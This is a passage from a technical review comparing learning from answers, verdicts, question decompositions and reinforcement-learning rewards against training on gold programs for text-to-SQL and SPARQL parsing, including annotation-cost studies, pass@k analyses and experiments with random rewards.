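On the 1,639 test questions, training on programs produced about 84 more fully correct answers than training on answers. The system trained on answers often chose a relation close to the right one. For the question of which songs Justin Bieber writes, for instance, a program might look up the tracks he recorded instead of his compositions. The two lists probably overlap a lot, so the wrong program can earn a high score in training.

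Yih and colleagues think the size of Freebase best explains why annotated programs help. Many paths lead from an entity to the right answer, and an annotated program rules out those that don't match the question's meaning. They expect programs to help less in domains with few such paths.

In practice, the gap may also be larger than 4.9 points. The experiment used the newly annotated questions, whose answers the experts had checked through their programs. In a sample of 50 questions, only 66% of the original crowd workers' answers were completely correct. A system trained on the crowd workers' answers would probably have done worse.

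### What a label costs

Yih and colleagues found that programs can be faster to collect than answers, although Clarke and colleagues had assumed they were much harder to collect. One expert labeled the same 50 questions both ways, taking an average of 82 seconds per question to find the answers on the Freebase website and 21 seconds to specify a program. Of the programs, 94% were correct, compared with 92% of the answers.

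The expert chose options in an interface, and software assembled them into a SPARQL query. For the question "who voiced meg on family guy?", the interface first offers two entities, the character Meg Griffin and the show. The expert chooses Meg, picks "actor" from a list of relations, and adds the conditions that the series is *Family Guy* and that the performance is a voice role. Only about 3% of the questions in the dataset needed a query the interface could not express. Collecting answers took longer than building queries, partly because some questions have many answers, and listing them all can take more time than describing what they have in common.

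At these rates, labelling the 3,098 training questions with programs would take about 18 hours, compared with 71 hours for answers. Roth's estimate of five minutes for an expert annotation is 14 times the 21 seconds measured here, so the annotation tool can evidently matter as much as the type of label.

The study is too small to be conclusive, however. Most of the questions were simple, and the expert saw each one twice, which could have sped up whichever method came second. The figures also leave out the work of building the interface and the expert's higher pay. The time recorded for answers is for someone who has to look them up, whereas a user who already knows the answer can give it immediately. The result may also not hold for complicated SQL. *CAPER* (2026) still describes executable annotations for text-to-SQL as expensive and dependent on SQL expertise, and instead tries to derive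 feedback on individual clauses from execution results.

### Adding a description of the steps

Non-experts can also provide supervision that is more detailed than an answer but less formal than a program. *Weakly Supervised Text-to-SQL Parsing through Question Decomposition* (Wolfson, Deutch and Berant, 2021) combines answers with question decompositions, which break a question into steps in near-English. For "What is the ship name that caused most total injuries?", the steps are to find the ships, find the injuries, count the injuries for each ship, pick the ship with the highest count, and give its name. Crowd workers can write these steps without knowing SQL or the database.

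Fixed rules translate each step of a question's decomposition into SQL, guessing which column each phrase refers to. The computer runs the candidate queries and keeps the first that returns the stored answer. This produced a query for 77.8% of 9,313 questions. Wolfson and colleagues read 100 of these queries and judged that 95 interpreted the question correctly, so the decompositions had removed most of the spurious programs that a search guided only by answers tends to find.

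They then fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained language model, on different versions of the training data:

| Training data | Execution accuracy, Spider | Execution accuracy, GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| All gold queries | 68.0% | 82.1% |
| Gold queries only where the search had succeeded | 66.4% | 79.4% |
| Queries found from answers and written decompositions | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Queries found from answers and predicted decompositions | 62.9% | 70.4% |

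The second row separates two reasons for the gap. On Spider, 1.6 of the 2.2 points disappear when both models train on the same questions, and the remaining 0.6 is within the variation between runs. Nearly all the loss therefore came from questions for which the search found nothing. On GeoQuery, 4.9 points remain. Some of its questions depend on local conventions that general rules don't cover, such as "major river" meaning one longer than about 750 kilometres in the database's units. The weakly supervised model outputs decompositions that the same rules translate, so it probably fails on such questions at test time too.

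Wolfson and colleagues also tested the Spider models on four datasets whose databases were new to them. The weakly supervised model did better than the fully supervised one on three, including GeoQuery, where it scored 40.4% against 33.6%. It did worse on Yelp, which had only 66 test questions. The format of the programs may explain the better results more than the supervision does, since decompositions stay close to the question, while gold SQL reflects the habits of whoever wrote it.

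This is stronger supervision than answers alone. Even the version with predicted decompositions relied on 700 written ones for Spider questions. Wolfson and colleagues also acknowledge that people may struggle to work out answers by hand from a large database.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same model

In *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) compared training on gold queries with training on answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write SPARQL queries for DBLP, a database of computer science publications. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on 7,000 gold queries, and another by GRPO on the same questions. The GRPO reward depended mainly on how well the response to the model's query matched the stored answer. Smaller rewards covered the output's format and length and whether the query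 used all the entities and relations named in the prompt.

| Model | All test questions | Questions from new templates |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, answering directly | 7% | 6% |
| GRPO on answers | 47% | 53% |
| GRPO, also rewarded for resembling the gold query | 44% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on gold queries | 69% | 40% |

The model learned a great deal from feedback on its answers but still scored 22 points below fine-tuning. The gap was only three points on questions about a single fact, but 27 on superlatives and comparisons and 29 on questions that combine alternative conditions. Adding a reward for similarity to the gold query did not help, perhaps because it penalized correct queries that were worded differently.

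One likely reason for the gap is that Qwen3 could explore very little, since it sampled only four queries per question in a single pass through the data. Before training, it answered 11% of the test questions correctly when it reasoned first, so at most about 37% of its early groups of four would have contained an exact match. Liang, Jordan and Klein's parser could test 100 candidates in each of five rounds. Partial credit gave Qwen3 something to learn from in the other groups, but little information about how to build a complicated query.

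The order reverses, with GRPO ahead of fine-tuning, on the roughly 19% of test questions whose templates were absent from the training data. Pfeifer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model rely on the templates, whereas GRPO rewards any wording that produces the right answer. That is plausible, but the GRPO model scored higher on these questions than on the rest, so they may also be easier in some respects. They also use the same database and vocabulary as the training questions. Each result comes from one run, and the two methods trained different parts of the model, with GRPO updating every weight and fine-tuning training small added components. Pfeifer and colleagues did not test whether either model lost skills on other tasks.

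Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, got the opposite overall result with SQL. On BIRD, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 47.6% before training, 49.4% after fine-tuning and 56.1% after reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning used only 913 examples, while reinforcement learning used 9,007 questions. The fine-tuning examples were reasoning and queries written by DeepSeek-R1 rather than gold queries, and were kept only if the query returned the right result. The experiment therefore compares imitating a stronger model on a few examples with practising on about ten times as many questions. Both methods needed gold queries to check the results.

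Replacing annotators with execution shifts much of the work from people to machines. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differed far more in compute than in data. Fine-tuning took 20 minutes on four graphics processors, while reinforcement learning took 60 hours on eight faster ones, about 360 times as many processor-hours. In the DBLP experiment, reinforcement learning took about 30 hours on two processors, mostly because training had to wait for the database to run the model's queries.

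Reinforcement learning has an even larger lead in comparisons across published systems, but these comparisons don't show how much the rewards contributed. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* lists a supervised score of 62.0% on BIRD and scores of up to 73.5% for systems trained with execution rewards or combinations of rewards. These scores come from different papers, which used different models and data.

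### The gaps side by side

The table lists the experiments in which the same model, or a nearly identical system, learned from each kind of signal. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for WebQuestions, which uses average F1.

| Experiment | Test questions | Weaker signal | Full supervision | Weaker signal's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | GeoQuery | Right-or-wrong verdicts | 80.4 | 73.2 | 7.2 |
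| Yih and colleagues | WebQuestions | Answers | 71.7 | 66.8 | 4.9 |
| Herzig and colleagues | WikiSQL | Answers | 86.4 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Wolfson and colleagues | Spider | Answers and decompositions | 68.0 | 65.8 | 2.2 |
| Wolfson and colleagues | GeoQuery | Answers and decompositions | 82.1 | 74.5 | 7.6 |
| Pfeifer and colleagues | DBLP, all | Answers | 69 | 47 | 22 |
| Pfeifer and colleagues | DBLP, new templates | Answers | 40 | 53 | −13 |

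For Herzig and colleagues' TaPas, full supervision meant training on the correct cells and operation, since the system doesn't write queries. The BIRD result from *Think2SQL* is missing because neither of its models was trained on gold queries. Kulkarni and Srikumar's work is also missing because they didn't fine-tune a model on gold queries for comparison.

The gap between weak feedback and full supervision seems to depend on the number of training questions as well as database size. GeoQuery is the smallest database here but has two of the larger gaps, while WikiSQL and Spider cover many databases and have the smallest gaps. With only 250 or 547 training questions, each one the learner fails to solve removes a larger share of the training data, and there are fewer others to rule out a spurious program.

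### Combining programs with feedback

A few programs could give a learner its first successes, but this does not always help a model that is already competent. When Papicchio and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their fine-tuned 7B model, it reached between 51.6% and 53.7%, below the 56.1% from reinforcement learning alone. The fine-tuning may have tied the model to the way DeepSeek-R1 reasons, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored only 51.8% on this task.

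Some later systems start with far fewer supervised examples. SQL-R1 used 2.5 million synthetic examples for fine-tuning, then 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning. *ACE-SQL* (2026) uses 14,184 examples for fine-tuning and 2,913 difficult questions for reinforcement learning. Half of the fine-tuning examples teach the model to choose columns, and half teach it to write queries. *ACE-SQL* produced these examples by sampling 16 outputs, taking a vote, and discarding any whose query did not return the gold result, so execution also helped prepare the supervised data.

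*COAL-SQL* (2026) uses gold queries when every sampled query fails and GRPO therefore has nothing to learn from. For questions the model gets wrong, a stronger model receives the gold query and writes reasoning that leads to a query. The example is kept for training only if that query returns the gold result. This check does not verify the reasoning, which could be a poor justification for a query the stronger model had already seen. Still, the approach suggests that it is sensible to spend an annotation budget on gold queries for questions the model never solves, and to let it practise on those it sometimes solves.

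### Whether the feedback teaches anything new

When a model improves after training on feedback about whether its answers are correct, it may have learned something new or only become more consistent at something it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original model even when k is large.

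In tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images, trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when both had 128 attempts.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training can have this effect because, with eight attempts per group, a model that succeeds 2% of the time fails every attempt in about 85% of groups, so the hard problem rarely contributes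 an update while updates from easier problems keep changing the model.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 difficult grade-school problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For code, passing all the unit tests by chance is very unlikely. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, further evidence that it could already produce them.

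Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Each trained model's accuracy with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the original model's with 256 attempts. By contrast, a model trained to imitate written solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its original at every number of attempts tested. Full solutions from a stronger model can show a learner steps it would not have tried, while a verdict applies only to what the learner produces. Reinforcement learning also causes a kind of forgetting, since the trained model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before.

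Later work suggests that this is a limit of common training methods rather than of feedback in general. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* traces part of the problem to the objective. In terms of pass@k, the gradient of the log-likelihood for a question is a weighted sum:

`∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …`

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so it does not directly encourage the model to preserve solutions that appear once in many attempts. MaxRL keeps more of the terms and usually avoided the narrowing with the same kind of verdict, so the objective must cause some of the narrowing.

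*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the teacher's guidance carries more information than a verdict of right or wrong, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation extends the range of problems a model can solve.

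Yue and colleagues studied open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained with modest compute by the standards of leading companies. They leave open whether much longer training, better exploration or several rounds of interaction with an environment would change the result.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility that some models hardly need correct feedback at all. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse substitutes. One rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong answer. Another gave each output a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

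| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data had been collected. The other rewards changed accuracy on it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Most models outside the Qwen family gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards.

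Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python while reasoning, even though nothing runs the code. Before training, it did this for 65% of the problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. All the flawed rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. This increase can explain only part of the improvement in accuracy. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

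In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could reinforce a model's existing habits. Suppose GRPO limits each update to between 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's previous probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which it can never reach because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but only the decreases are limited, so on balance it rises. For rare tokens, both limits apply. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which happened to be useful for Qwen2.5-Math.

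*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers memorization as another explanation. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to zero and 2%. The model had apparently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining, and training with any reward may have helped it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training activates memorized answers.

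To rule this out, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. The model trained with correct rewards also did better than the original could in 16 attempts. This is some evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion, but 16 attempts may be too few to test it, because their original models overtook the trained ones only with tens or hundreds of attempts.

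Memorization can't fully explain why random rewards help, either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated problems and found that random rewards could still improve some versions of OLMo-2, whose developers release copies from every stage of pretraining. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not random ones. Copies from the last stage, which uses more carefully chosen text, sometimes improved a great deal with either kind of reward.

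The most controlled test compared two copies of a model, one from just before the last stage of training and the other from just after that stage began. Both trained on the same outputs with the same random rewards. When the outputs came from the later copy, average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the earlier copy and 13.7 points for the later one. This difference must come from the models, since everything else was identical. The best single run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the averages are a better guide because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers.

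Researchers have not settled on one explanation. Gupta and Joshi offer a third, that stronger models produce fewer wrong outputs that could be rewarded by chance. They also note that the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on updates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied a model's outputs are. In all these accounts, what the model learned before any feedback matters a great deal.

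Pretraining can therefore make response-driven learning look more effective than it is. When a model improves on a familiar benchmark, part of the gain can come from practice with the output format or from recalling old answers. Training with random rewards measures that part of the gain, and testing on new data reduces it. Mao and colleagues also found that two copies of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% accuracy, but their best runs with correct rewards ended at 8.5% and 55%. Starting accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much a model can learn from feedback on whether its answers are correct.

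### When the gap closes

Learning from responses comes closest to full supervision when the learner finds a correct program for most questions and few spurious ones. Decompositions achieved this on Spider. A strong pretrained model helps the learner find correct programs, and extra databases or test cases help expose spurious ones. A large and varied set of questions helps with both, because success on easy questions carries over to harder ones.

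Weak feedback still falls short of full supervision when a model rarely succeeds and can make only a few attempts, especially if its task requires long programs with several interacting parts. It also falls short when many wrong paths lead to the right answer, as in Freebase. More computation can help a learner that finds too few successes, but it may only find more spurious programs if these get the same responses as correct ones. Theory shows that no number of extra questions will fix errors that never affect a response.

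Whether a remaining gap in accuracy matters depends on how much work each kind of supervision takes. Someone who can specify a program in 21 seconds has little reason to spend 82 seconds finding its answer. Where unit tests already exist, or users judge results in the course of their work, collecting feedback may take almost no extra effort, and a less accurate system can catch up by learning from many more examples.

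These conclusions apply to answers more than to programs. Nearly every score in the table counts a spurious program as correct if its response is right, and a learner trained on responses is more likely to produce such programs than one trained on gold queries. Scoring the programs directly, or running them on altered databases, would probably widen most of the gaps.
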